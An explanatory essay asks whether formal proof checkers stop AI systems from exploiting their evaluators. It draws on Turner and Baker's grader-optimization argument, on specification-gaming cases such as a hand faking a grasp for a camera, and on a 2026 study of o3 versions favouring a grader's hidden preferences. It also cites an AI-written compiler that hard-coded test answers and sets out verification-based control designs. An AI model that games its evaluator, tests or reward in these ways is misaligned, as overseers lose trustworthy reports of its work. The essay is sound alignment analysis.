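# Whether formally specified verifiers stop an AI from exploiting its evaluator

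## The argument that optimizers exploit their evaluators

An AI system exploits its evaluator when it finds plans that the evaluator rates highly but that aren't what the system's designers wanted. One proposed defence replaces the usual evaluator, a person or a trained neural network, with a program that checks mathematical proofs. The program accepts only plans that come with a proof that they meet a written requirement.

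The argument involves an *actor* that proposes plans and an *evaluator* that rates them or simply accepts or rejects them. The actor may be a whole agent or one component of a system. The evaluator may be a person, a network that predicts what that person would think, a formula, or a proof checker. The designers' *intent* is what they actually want, whether or not anyone has written it down. A plan is a sequence of actions, and the plan space is the set of all sequences available to the actor. With ten choices at each of fifty steps, the space holds 10⁵⁰ plans, and the evaluator's designers examine only a tiny fraction of them.

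Small cases of exploitation are common. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people watched a simulated hand through a camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Both systems found these tricks by trial and error during training. The argument below concerns a more worrying case, in which an agent plans ahead and has a motive to look for such tricks.

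### The diamond-making agent

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker set out the general argument in 2022. In their example, designers want an AI to make an enormous number of diamonds. They build an evaluator that reads a plan and predicts how many diamonds it would produce, then train an actor to find plans that the evaluator rates highly.

Suppose the training works perfectly, so that the actor wants high ratings and cares about diamonds only so far as diamond-making plans get them. While the actor is weak, those are the highest-rated plans it can think of, so it makes diamonds. But the evaluator misjudges some plans and wildly overrates a few. A human evaluator, for instance, might overrate a plan whose wording persuades them the way a very good sales pitch would. A stronger actor searches more widely and may also work out how the evaluator assigns ratings. It eventually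 finds the overrated plans and prefers them to every honest plan because their ratings are higher. This happens without any malfunction, and the more completely the training succeeded, the harder the actor looks for the evaluator's mistakes.

Turner and Baker retell this as a parable about a mother whose son is goofing off at school. She can give him one of two motives. *Value-child* cares about working hard and behaving well. *Evaluation-child* cares about doing whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, which he predicts using a mental model of her. At first, nobody can tell the two apart. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that his model of her rates plans slightly higher if they involve spending time near the teacher. He starts to work a little less and spend a little more time around the gym. As he gets smarter,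 he studies the model itself, and he might discover that some string of scribbles on a blackboard gets a rating of ten million, when an excellent school day gets a nine. He has no reason not to write it, since he only cares about getting a high rating.

Value-child can also misjudge what hard work requires or fall for someone else's bad advice. But he does not look for ways to be fooled, because a plan that only appears to involve hard work is of no use to him. The parable does not explain how a parent or developer would instil value-child's motive rather than evaluation-child's or a near miss. That is a serious gap if one reads the parable as a recipe, but it does not undermine the description of what goes wrong with evaluation-child.

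Turner and Baker argue that the same problem arises without two separate components, in a single agent that scores every possible plan with a fixed function and executes the one with the top score. Suppose the function predicts the state of the world in a hundred years and counts the diamonds in it. The winning plan may create a great many diamonds that exist only briefly at the hundred-year mark. It may also have consequences that the function predicts badly wrong, or fill the world with objects that meet the function's definition of a diamond but that people would not recognise as diamonds. Suppose instead that a group of enhanced humans spends five thousand years thinking about each plan before scoring it. Some possible plan would probably impair their thinking and cause them to give it a huge score.

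Turner and Baker argue that simpler goals do not help much. They claim that a superintelligent actor would still exploit the evaluator when the task is petting dogs, moving a single strawberry or playing tic-tac-toe, and they infer that the difficulty comes from the arrangement and not from the goal. The tic-tac-toe claim is plausible only if the actor can carry out plans in the real world, where judging that "a game of tic-tac-toe took place and X won" involves judgements about cameras, paper and people. An actor that can only place marks on the board has nothing to exploit, because a few lines of code can judge every finished game correctly. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of the world the evaluator has to judge.

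Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train an evaluator that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were reasonably smarter than the actor. These are one researcher's estimates, and they concern trained evaluators. A proof checker is a program that people write, so the estimates do not directly apply to it.

### Selection for upward errors

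The argument builds on a statistical effect that is not specific to AI. Suppose someone estimates the value of several options, and each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If they pick the option with the highest estimate, it will tend to be worth less than estimated, because the highest estimate usually reflects both a good option and an upward error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

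Their illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, uses three options that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of it is error. With ten such options the average rises to about 1.5, with a thousand to about 3.2, and with a million to about 4.9.

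The error in the winner's estimate grows slowly, by less than two standard deviations when the number of options goes from a thousand to a million. The curse also does not imply that the choice was bad. If the options differ a lot and the errors are small, the top-rated option is still likely to be among the best, though less good than it looked. Someone who weighs three research projects in a grumpy mood may pick the second-best, but that does little harm.

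Two things make the effect severe in the diamond case. First, the evaluator's errors do not follow a bell curve. One plan in a trillion might make the evaluator output its largest possible number, and a wide enough search will then return that plan, however good the other plans are. Second, an actor that understands its evaluator can work backward from the evaluator's weaknesses and construct a plan that exploits them, rather than sampling plans until it finds one.

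Smith and Winkler also described a standard statistical remedy, which is to start from a prior expectation about how good such options usually are and discount surprisingly high estimates accordingly. This works well when the prior and the assumed size of the errors are about right. Turner and Baker object that both are now part of the evaluator too, so a search over a vast space of plans will find any large flaw in the prior.

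### What makes an agent a grader optimizer

Turner calls an evaluator a "grader" and calls evaluation-child's motive *grader optimization*. The term applies only when the evaluator's output is the main or only thing the actor pursues. Turner added this clarification in December 2022, after many readers had taken the term to cover any agent that rates its options before choosing.

Suppose someone thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun. This person evaluates the plans in order to have a fun day, and will drop a plan on learning that it only sounds fun and would in fact be miserable. A second person, whose single aim in life is to find the plan that they themselves would rate as the most fun, won't care about the same warning as long as the rating stays high. An agent's response to learning that its evaluator is wrong about a plan is therefore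 a fair test of which kind of agent it is.

The term also does not cover using an evaluator during training. Developers routinely score a model's behaviour and adjust the model toward what scored well, which is called reinforcement learning. A model trained this way may pursue high scores, or it may pursue something else that happened to earn them. Turner's argument applies to the finished agent's motive and leaves open which motive training will produce.

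*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that instilled one of two opposite beliefs about those preferences, then measured the difference in behaviour. They tested gpt-oss-120b and successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from its reinforcement learning run. Models trained with reinforcement learning but without safety training tended to favour the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. On some coding and alignment tasks, this tendency grew during the o3 run. Training versions of gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward also strengthened it.

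In an example from OpenAI's account of the work, researchers asked a late version of the model for a random odd number, in a prompt that also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewards even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. These versions had no safety training, so the result does not carry over to the models that people use. A measurable tendency to optimize for the grader is also much weaker than optimizing for nothing else. Still, the result is evidence against the view that grader optimization arises only when someone designs it in.

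### A locked vault and a mathematical function

In Turner and Baker's argument, the actor exploits the evaluator by submitting a plan that the evaluator overrates. The argument is commonly misread as being about tampering. In Krakovna and colleagues' example of tampering, a very advanced system hijacks the computer on which it runs and sets its own reward signal to a high value. Good security might prevent that, but the actor can still submit an overrated plan even if the evaluator is isolated so that it only receives plans and returns ratings.

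The evaluator need not be a physical object. An agent could choose plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them if he thought about them for a while, and it could search for plans that would have fooled him even though he is dead. Similarly, the evaluator can be a purely mathematical function from action sequences to expected numbers of diamonds.

This last point means that expressing the evaluator in mathematics does not by itself answer the argument. A computer can calculate a function without error, and the function can still give its highest value to a plan that would appal the people who wrote the function. If a formal check helps, it does so by replacing an estimate of how good a plan is with a proof that the plan has a stated property.

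### What a proof establishes

A *formal specification* is a mathematical statement of what a plan or program must satisfy. The essay *Prediction* (2025) describes the usual practice, in which engineers write a specification for a piece of code and then prove that the code always meets it, even in odd cases that nobody thought to test. They have done this for an operating system kernel and a C compiler, among other things, though the practice remained fringe for decades.

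A proof of this kind is a long chain of small steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by the rules of a fixed logic. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts the chain only if every step does. The best-known one in current AI work belongs to Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof system. According to the Lean manual, its core is a minimal *kernel* that only checks proofs. A correct kernel rejects a bad proof no matter how devious or confused the software outside it is, including an AI that searches for proofs. The kernel also has no feelings that an AI could exploit to get a bad proof accepted.

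*Soundness* is the property of accepting only what is true in the logic or model in use. A sound checker can still reject good plans, and one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness is attractive because it rules out upward errors about the stated property, which are the errors the optimizer's curse selects for. The creator of Lean makes this case strongly in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), arguing that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed set of tests and citing an AI-written C compiler that hard-coded values to satisfy its test suite. But "a proof cannot be gamed", the essay says, because it covers every input.

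A program can provably meet its specification without doing what its developer wanted. Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and writes this specification: for every input list, the output list is in order, meaning that no number comes before a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification. The empty list contains no numbers, so none comes before a smaller one, and the condition holds *vacuously*. The proof is very short, and a sound checker accepts it.

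The checker has made no mistake here, because the proof is valid and shows that the program meets the specification the developer wrote. But the developer wanted a sorted version of the input and got a program that throws the input away. An optimizer would make this outcome likely. If it looks for the shortest program the checker will accept, or the one with the easiest proof, it will find the empty-list program long before any real sorting method.

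*Week 9*, a chapter of a programming course that uses Lean, gives the well-known repair. It requires the output of a sort to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged meets the second. Together they allow exactly one output for each list of numbers, so a program cannot cheat on the answer. But they do not limit how long the program may take. A program that tries every ordering until it finds one that works would pass, and for a list of twenty different numbers it might have to try more than two quintillion orderings.

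According to the Lean manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the proof and a human check whether the statement is the intended one. A statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so checking it takes much less reading than checking everything an AI produces. For sorting, the human has only two lines to check, though the first version of those lines was wrong. Miranda also warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, because it invites unearned confidence.

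Sorting is also an unusually easy case because its specification mentions only the program's input and output. Diamonds are outside the program, so to prove that a plan leads to them, one needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) state in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs. To check that no action of the system leads to a person coming to harm, one needs some account of which actions lead to harm.

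The *verifier* establishes that a plan, or the agent that makes the plans, meets the specification in the world model. The strongest result is a checked proof. When no proof is available, Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker certificates, such as an upper bound on the probability that the system violates the specification. They call such a bound sound if the true probability never exceeds it.

"True" in that definition means true relative to the world model, and a plan can exploit the model's errors. In one case from Krakovna and colleagues' collection, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. A proof that this gait moves the robot forward in the simulator could be valid, but a real robot that tried it would presumably stay where it was.

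Anyone building such a system, or deciding whether one is safe, therefore needs to know whether an exact check removes the exploitation that Turner and Baker describe and, if it does not, where the exploitation occurs instead.

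## What has to be true for an exact check to block exploitation

When a verifier accepts a plan *p*, it has established that *p* meets specification *S* in world model *M*. The designers want *p* to meet their intent *I* in the actual world *W*. An exact check blocks exploitation only if every plan that passes also does what the designers want. The proof alone doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't show that *S* captures *I* or that *M* matches *W*.

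### Three ways for an accepted plan to be bad

Getting from the verdict to what the designers want takes three statements:

1. *p* meets *S* in *M*.
2. *p* meets *S* in *W*.
3. *p* meets *I* in *W*.

A plan is bad if statement 3 is false. Every bad plan that the verifier accepts therefore falls into exactly one class, depending on which statement is the first to be false. If statement 1 is false, the verifier accepted a plan that it should have rejected, which is a *checker error*. If statement 1 is true and statement 2 is false, the plan works in the model but not in reality, which is a *model error*. If only statement 3 is false, the plan does what the designers wrote down but not what they wanted, which is a *specification error*.

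Suppose an AI plans the pumping for a town's reservoir. The town wants safe drinking water, and the specification requires the water level to stay between two and eight metres for a week. The model of the reservoir includes a maximum rate of inflow from the river. In a checker error, a bug lets a faulty proof through, and the level would reach nine metres even in the model. In a model error, the proof is valid, but a storm brings in more water than the model allows for. In a specification error, the plan keeps the level within the limits by topping up the reservoir with untreated sewage.

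A plan can have several faults at once. A plan that relies on a checker bug might also pump in sewage, so fixing the bug would not make the plan good. Some faults also don't make a plan bad. For example, a cautious plan may still have room to spare when the river exceeds the modelled maximum.

Statement 2 also assumes that the terms in the specification refer to something outside the model. The water level in the model is a number, which could represent the height of the water at the dam or the reading on a gauge. Suppose a plan jams the gauge at five metres while the reservoir overflows. If the specification is about the gauge reading, the plan meets it in the world, and the error is in the specification. If the specification is about the height of the water, and the model assumes that the gauge is always right, the error is in the model. The designers have to settle what their terms refer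 to before they can tell whether to fix the specification or the model.

The division applies to plans rather than their outcomes. A specification may require the water level to stay within the limits with a probability of at least 99.9%. A plan can meet that requirement in reality and still end in a flood one time in a thousand. The flood is bad luck if the town would accept those odds; otherwise, the specification set the required probability too low.

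Soundness rules out checker errors, but not model errors or specification errors. In Turner and Baker's diamond example, a plan that relies on bad predictions exploits a model error, and a plan to make short-lived diamonds exploits a specification error.

### Rejecting whatever lacks a proof

A proof checker has one clear advantage over a neural network trained to evaluate plans. It rejects every plan without a valid proof, however strange or impressive, whereas the network rates every plan, including plans unlike anything it saw in training.

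Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, wanted similar caution from human evaluators. Turner and Baker allow their enhanced humans five thousand years to evaluate each plan. Dai would spend almost all of that time on slow, careful self-improvement, then return an error code instead of looking at any plan that still seemed unsafe to evaluate. Turner replied that the actor would still win unless the whole procedure was a perfectly robust mathematical function from plans to grades.

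That is a strong reply to a human committee, because people can be wrong about which plans are safe to read. It is weaker against a proof checker, which follows a fixed mechanical rule. A sound checker is a perfectly robust function, in Turner's sense, for whether *p* meets *S* in *M*, but not for whether *p* meets *I* in *W*.

### How often a passing plan is bad

To see what changes when an exact check replaces a noisy rating, consider the noisy case first. Suppose the true values of plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the evaluator adds an independent error with the same distribution. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 4.9, so the highest of a million ratings averages about 6.9. Value and error contribute equally to the top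 rating on average, so the winning plan's true value averages about 3.4.

This is well below the rating of 6.9, but the plan is still excellent. The plan with the highest true value among the million is worth about 4.9. But this result depends on the errors following a bell curve. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 also triggers a fault that makes the evaluator output 1,000. A million plans contain about ten of these, and one of them will almost certainly win. If the fault is unrelated to a plan's value, the winner is worth zero on average, no better than a plan picked at random.

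Now suppose the evaluator gives an exact pass or fail instead of a rating. Suppose also that 1 plan in 1,000 is good and passes, 1 in 1,000,000 is bad and passes, and the rest fail. A million plans then contain about a thousand good plans that pass and one bad plan that passes. If the system draws plans at random and carries out the first that passes, that plan is bad about 0.1% of the time. At these proportions, the figure doesn't depend on the size of the plan space.

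But a search need not draw plans at random. Let *g* be the fraction of all plans that are good and pass, *b* the fraction that are bad and pass, and λ the number of times more easily the search reaches a bad passing plan than a good one. Then the share of accepted plans that are bad is

λ*b* / (*g* + λ*b*).

If the search is 10,000 times as likely to reach a given loophole as a given good plan, the one loophole in the example counts as much as 10,000 good plans. There are only 1,000 good plans, so about 91% of accepted plans are bad. The table shows the results for two values of *b*, with *g* fixed at 1 in 1,000.

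| λ | Share bad if *b* is 1 in a million | Share bad if *b* is 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 50% |

Removing 999 of every 1,000 loopholes protects well against a weak search but much less against a strong one. λ stops mattering only when *b* is exactly zero. Soundness is worth having because it eliminates checker errors, but model errors and specification errors also count towards *b*.

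The formula also shows that a stricter specification can make accepted plans less trustworthy. Suppose the designers add a requirement that removes half of the loopholes but nine-tenths of the good plans. With a random search, the share of accepted plans that are bad rises from 0.1% to about 0.5%. The system would also find acceptable plans less often, which may be good in itself.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows λ for a real system. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses what would raise or lower it when trained "helper" models supervise or inspect a main system. It argues that the main system is more likely to exploit a helper that directly supplies its training signal, and less likely to exploit one whose output has little to do with its goal. The danger also grows if the main system understands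 its own situation or has more computing power to develop an exploit. The same considerations should apply to a verifier, since they concern a system's reasons and resources for finding errors, not whether the evaluator is trained or formally specified.

There is also reason to doubt that *b* would be much smaller than *g*. Turner and Baker considered an evaluator whose ratings stop at 1, so many plans can tie for the top. They thought some good plans would quite possibly get a 1, but expected lots of bad plans to get it too. A pass or fail verdict is the simplest rating of this kind.

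They also argued that shorter tricks take up more of the plan space. Suppose a plan has fifty steps with ten choices at each. A loophole needs twenty particular steps at the start, an honest plan needs twenty-four, and the later steps make no difference. Then 10³⁰ plans use the loophole and 10²⁶ use the honest route, so even a random search finds the loophole 10,000 times as often. This assumes that a loophole exists and is shorter than the honest route. The empty-list program was such a loophole in the first sorting specification, but the repaired specification accepts no wrong output.

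### Plans that the designers could not have written

When asked whether a perfect evaluator would solve the problem, Turner answered yes in theory and no in practice. A follow-up essay, *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), grants that there are functions whose top-rated plan is one people would really want. Some might even be safe for AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, to maximise. Turner objects that nobody will find these functions, and that a design that needs one commits its builders to judging every plan the AI might come up with.

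One reader objected that the argument proved too much. The reader imagined an evaluator that gives a 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing bubble gum in one extremely specific way, and a 0 to every other plan. An agent that maximises this rating will sit down and chew the gum. Turner called the objection fair and agreed that listing a few permitted plans is safe from the optimizer's curse, because the agent can't fool such an evaluator. A listed plan can still turn out badly, but that would be the mistake of the people who listed it rather than the result of a search for plans that exploit the evaluator.

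Turner then proposed the rule that nobody knows how to design a maximising agent that acts in the real world and chooses a plan that its designers could not have specified themselves but that does what they wanted. Turner's examples of what designers might want were picking five flowers and making ten diamonds. Turner claimed that the protection a list gives will "evaporate" once designers try to verify good outcomes that they could not have brought about themselves.

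In an idealized setting, an exact check can make exploitation impossible. Suppose an actor has to factor 8,051, and the checker accepts any two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051. Only 83 and 97 pass. For a number hundreds of digits long, the designers may be unable to find the factors themselves, but a computer can check a proposed pair almost instantly. However intelligent the actor is, it can't find a wrong pair that passes, because none exists. The checker must require numbers greater than one, because otherwise the actor could submit 1 and 8,051.

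Turner's rule covers only plans that an agent carries out in reality, so factoring does not refute it. A railway timetable is closer to the disputed cases. Planners might be unable to write a good timetable for five hundred trains by hand, but they can require that no two trains occupy the same stretch of track at once. A timetable that cancels every train meets this requirement, so they also require every advertised service to run. The next timetable might include every service but leave passengers only two minutes to change platforms. It might also require trains to brake as fast as they do in the model, which is faster than they brake on wet rails.

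The planners lose some protection here, but they don't lose all of it as soon as the timetable becomes too complicated for them to write. How much they lose depends on what the specification and model leave out, and on how much freedom the actor has to use those omissions. An actor that can only choose departure times has few ways to cause harm. Turner similarly expects the problem to be "pretty tame" when the agent has very few actions available. But Turner thinks that an action consisting of three paragraphs of English already gives a smart agent enough room to exploit its evaluator.

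Whether the designers could have written the plan themselves is therefore the wrong test, but listing plans does differ from specifying them. Designers who list the permitted plans can judge each one against their intent before the agent acts. Designers who write a specification need a claim about plans that nobody has seen: for every *p*, if *p* meets *S* in *M*, then *p* meets *I* in *W*. When commenters pressed Turner on whether some clean rule could forbid all the plans that fool an evaluator, Turner saw no reason to expect one, since an adversary would aim at the boundary of whatever rule it faced. Turner was most confident of this for plans that "you can't generate but can maybe verify", which are the plans for which people want formal verification. Aiming at the boundary gains the actor nothing in factoring, where the rule permits exactly what the designers want, but with diamonds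 and flowers the actor can look for plans that the rule permits and the designers don't want.

Dai offered a counterexample in which the plan does affect the real world. Turner had objected to an AI that seeks high ratings from a simulated superintelligent civilisation, but not to one that works out which program a wise and altruistic branch of humanity would recommend, runs it and shuts itself off. Dai pointed out that the simulated civilisation could work out the same program, X, and give a 1 to the plan "run X, then shut down without doing anything else" and a 0 to any other text. No plan can exploit this text comparison, even though the designers could not have written X themselves.

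Turner agreed that this works if comparing the texts is enough. It fails if the evaluators also have to understand the actor's hidden context, for instance to check that the text of X is not a dangerous program in another programming language. Turner thought the second case was more likely and tentatively kept the original view.

Dai's point was logically correct, but the scheme gives the actor nothing to do, because the evaluators have already found the plan by the time the actor submits it. Dai did not present the scheme as a realistic way to build a safe AI. Turner's worry about the other programming language is relevant to any verifier. A formal language gives each program a precise meaning, but a particular computer has to run the program, and statement 2 covers whether that computer behaves as the model describes.

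### An evaluator that is robust enough

Turner argued that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with plan length, and that badly overrating even one of them will almost always ruin everything in the limit. In the discussion of *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that an evaluator can have errors as long as it is robust enough that the agent in question cannot exploit them.

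The two disagree partly because they have different agents in mind. Any value of *b* above zero is too large for a search of unlimited strength, but a small enough *b* will do for an actual agent with limited resources. An evaluator is then "robust enough" only relative to a particular actor, and may stop being so when the actor improves. Shah answered that a good evaluator would reject plans that make the AI much more capable without improving the evaluator to match.

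Shah also expected a good evaluator to see much more than the finished plan. If the plan is to synthesise a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, someone who sees only the sequence may have no idea what it is for. Shah would show the evaluator all the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the AI's entire training history.

By this standard, a proof checker alone has too little information. It receives the plan and a proof that the plan meets the specification, but the proof need not include the actor's reasons for choosing the plan. If the specification forbids a list of known toxins, a valid proof may show that the sequence produces none of them without showing what it does produce. So Shah's reply supports using a verifier alongside other oversight more than relying on the verifier alone.

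Shah also argued that Turner's preferred alternative, giving the AI a direct desire for diamonds, runs into the same difficulty. Suppose that during training the AI puts a picture of diamonds in front of its camera, and the developers reward it because they think the diamonds are real. They may end up with an AI that wants pictures of diamonds. Shah concluded that developers need accurate evaluation to instil the right motive, and that if they had it, they could also build an evaluator that is hard to fool.

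Shah called this argument loose and said its main weakness is that evaluations that are right 80% of the time might be enough to instill a motive, while an evaluator whose approval the AI is seeking might need to be right more than 99% of the time. This difference matters for verifiers because an occasional wrong reward during training might do little damage, but an actor that wants its plans accepted can use the same loophole every time.

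### Simple evaluators that never change

In the same discussion, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought that Turner's target was narrower than evaluators in general. Byrnes expected catastrophic failure mainly from evaluators that people build directly, as opposed to ones that grow more complicated through learning as the range of possible plans widens. He saw more danger if the evaluator judges a plan only by its eventual consequences and ignores other warning signs, such as a resemblance to known forms of manipulation, or if the actor searches through huge numbers of very unusual plans. Turner replied that he disagreed with nothing in the comment.

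Most formal specifications fit this description. People write them, and they stay fixed while the actor searches. Many cover only results in the model, such as a water level, and not whether the method looks suspicious. Verifiers are also appealing partly because they let the actor search freely and propose plans that no person would have thought of. Making the check exact changes none of this, so if Byrnes is right about when evaluators fail, an exact check against a simple specification is still vulnerable to exploitation of errors in the model or the specification.

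Byrnes also described an evaluator that such failures would affect less. It compares each plan with a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and takes a weighted average. It would still work about as well without a few of those patterns. A formal specification can be far more fragile. Without its permutation requirement, the repaired sorting specification would again accept the program that returns an empty list.

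Designers can make a formal specification less like the evaluators that worried Byrnes. For the reservoir, they could forbid certain actions, such as opening the valve to the sewage works, whatever the effect on the water level. They could give the actor control of only a few pumps, or revise the specification whenever someone finds a loophole, though plans proved against the old version would then need new proofs. But each addition makes the specification longer, and people have to read it to judge whether it matches what they meant. A single line about the water level is easy to check but allows sewage, while a specification that covered everything the town means by safe drinking water might be too long for anyone to check with confidence.

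## Building an agent around a world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2022 the software engineer David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) wrote the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for getting useful work from a powerful AI that is assumed to be unsafe. In an interview on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple compares such an AI to uranium, which does useful work inside a well-built containment vessel. The AI stays contained, and only its products come out, such as a program or an engineering design, each with a proof that it meets stated criteria. Dalrymple and colleagues later described a wider family of such approaches, which they named *guaranteed safe AI*.

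The procedure has five steps. People write a world model, then a specification. An untrusted AI searches for a policy and a proof that the policy meets the specification in the model. A proof checker checks the proof. If the proof passes, people deploy the policy within stated limits. A *policy* is a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has observed so far, so it can respond to events, unlike a fixed list of actions. A water tank with one valve is simple enough to take through all five steps by hand.

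### Writing the world model

The tank's model has two variables, the water level and whether the valve is open. Water flows in at 0.8 to 1.2 metres of depth per hour, and an open valve drains 2 metres per hour. Every half hour, the level therefore rises by 0.4 to 0.6 metres if the valve is closed and falls by 0.4 to 0.6 metres if it is open.

The model gives no probabilities for the inflow, which may vary in any way within its range. Computer scientists call this *nondeterminism*, and the verifier must cover every behaviour the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way, since a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would probably be too complex for anyone to read. A warehouse model, for instance, could let a worker step anywhere within reach instead of predicting each step.

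Models of many systems need some probabilities but not all of them. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, used when too little is known to justify a single distribution. In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a credal set over what happens next. A guarantee must hold for every distribution in that set.

The tank shows why this is stronger than a guarantee for one distribution. Suppose the designers assume that the inflow takes a new random value every half hour, with all values from 0.8 to 1.2 metres per hour equally likely. A simple controller could ignore the level and alternate between closing the valve for half an hour and opening it for half an hour. The average inflow of 1 metre per hour would equal the average outflow. If the tank starts at 5 metres, the chance that the level goes below 2 or above 8 metres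 within a day is less than one in ten million.

But heavy rain can last all day. If the inflow stays at 1.2 metres per hour, the tank gains 0.2 metres every hour, and the water passes 8 metres in the fourteenth hour. The inflow stays within the range the designers assumed, but they wrongly assumed that each half hour's inflow is independent of the one before. A credal set that also contains the rainy day would rule out the timer.

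Averaging over several models does not fix this. Suppose there are a thousand equally weighted models, and a plan is harmless in 999 of them but certain to cause a disaster in the last. Its average risk is 0.1%, but its worst-case risk is 100%. An actor that only has to keep the average risk low can use plans that are harmful only in models with little weight. But if a plan's risk is at most 0.1% in every model, its average risk is also at most 0.1%, however the models are weighted.

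If the set is too wide, however, it rejects every controller. For example, if the inflow could stay at 2.5 metres per hour, no controller would pass, because even a permanently open valve drains only 2. Dalrymple hoped that credal sets could avoid this problem in much larger models while still catching exploits. Some member of the set would represent any trick an AI planned, and the policy would fail there. The set would still leave out events so improbable that no policy could guard against them. The tank example is too simple to test whether this would work.

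Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can look inside. At level 2, machine learning produces causal models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists already trust. At level 3, human experts audit the causal models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification must hold in every possible world.

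Experts can read every line of the tank model, so it reaches at least level 3. A model of an economy or an ecosystem would be far too large to write by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write much of it as readable code. An AI would then have helped write the evaluator, and human auditors would have to catch any mistakes it made or flaws it deliberately inserted.

### Writing the specification

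The tank's specification is that the level must stay between 2 and 8 metres at all times. Engineers routinely write requirements like this for automatic controllers. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications, from 0 to 7, this one is at level 3, which covers handwritten requirements for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.

The three lowest levels are no specification (level 0), a pool of human judges who go by intuition (level 1), and a text in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (level 2). Level 4 is a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts. For example, a rule for a self-driving car might state formally that the car never hits a pedestrian, while a trained network decides what counts as a pedestrian. A level 4 specification therefore still depends on a learned evaluator to interpret some of its terms, and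 an AI can exploit that evaluator's mistakes even if the proof is flawless.

At level 5, an AI writes the specification in parts and people audit every part. At level 6, people write a specification of comprehensive safety properties by hand, which would take great effort. A level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in every context.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that a policy can satisfy completely, in order to "relieve optimisation pressure". A controller that keeps the water within its limits has nothing further to gain, unlike an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible and can always look for a stranger plan that yields more. This removes one reason to choose extreme plans, though a bad plan can still pass verification.

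### Searching for a policy and a proof

Suppose an AI proposes a controller that reads the level every half hour. It opens the valve if the level is 6 metres or above, closes it if the level is 4 metres or below, and otherwise leaves it alone. The tank starts at 5 metres, with the valve either open or closed. The AI also claims that the level will always stay between 3.4 and 6.6 metres.

To prove this, suppose the level is in that range at some reading. If the valve is closed after the reading, the level must be below 6 metres, since the controller would otherwise have opened the valve. Over the next half hour the water can only rise, and by at most 0.6 metres, so it stays below 6.6. If the valve is open after the reading, the level must be above 4 metres. The water can then only fall, by at most 0.6 metres, so it stays above 3.4. In both cases the level is still in the range at the next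 reading, and the argument repeats. The starting level of 5 metres is in the range, so the water never leaves it, however the inflow varies between 0.8 and 1.2.

The specification allows 2 to 8 metres, so the controller passes with 1.4 metres to spare at each end. The proof covers infinitely many inflow patterns in one paragraph, which would be hard to match by testing. A test with random inflow patterns, redrawn every half hour, would almost certainly pass the timer too.

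An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Finding a useful one can take ingenuity, but checking it is routine. If the AI had claimed a range of 3.8 to 6.2 metres, the check would have failed, because a level of 5.9 metres with the valve closed can rise to 6.5, and the AI would have had to try again. The check is the same whether the AI found its answer by careful reasoning or by guessing.

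For more complicated systems, an AI can learn a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system has the property its designers want. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes how AI does the hard work of finding the certificate while the checker "stays small and trusted". The checker can be trusted only if it has no exploitable bugs.

### When there is no proof

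A full proof may be out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale of eleven levels. Level 0 offers no quantitative guarantee. Levels 1 to 3 are tests, from improvised ones to automated tests with randomised scenarios. Levels 4 and 5 use *fuzzing*, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to try to make the system fail. The program has access only to the system's responses at level 4, and also to the system's internal state at level 5.

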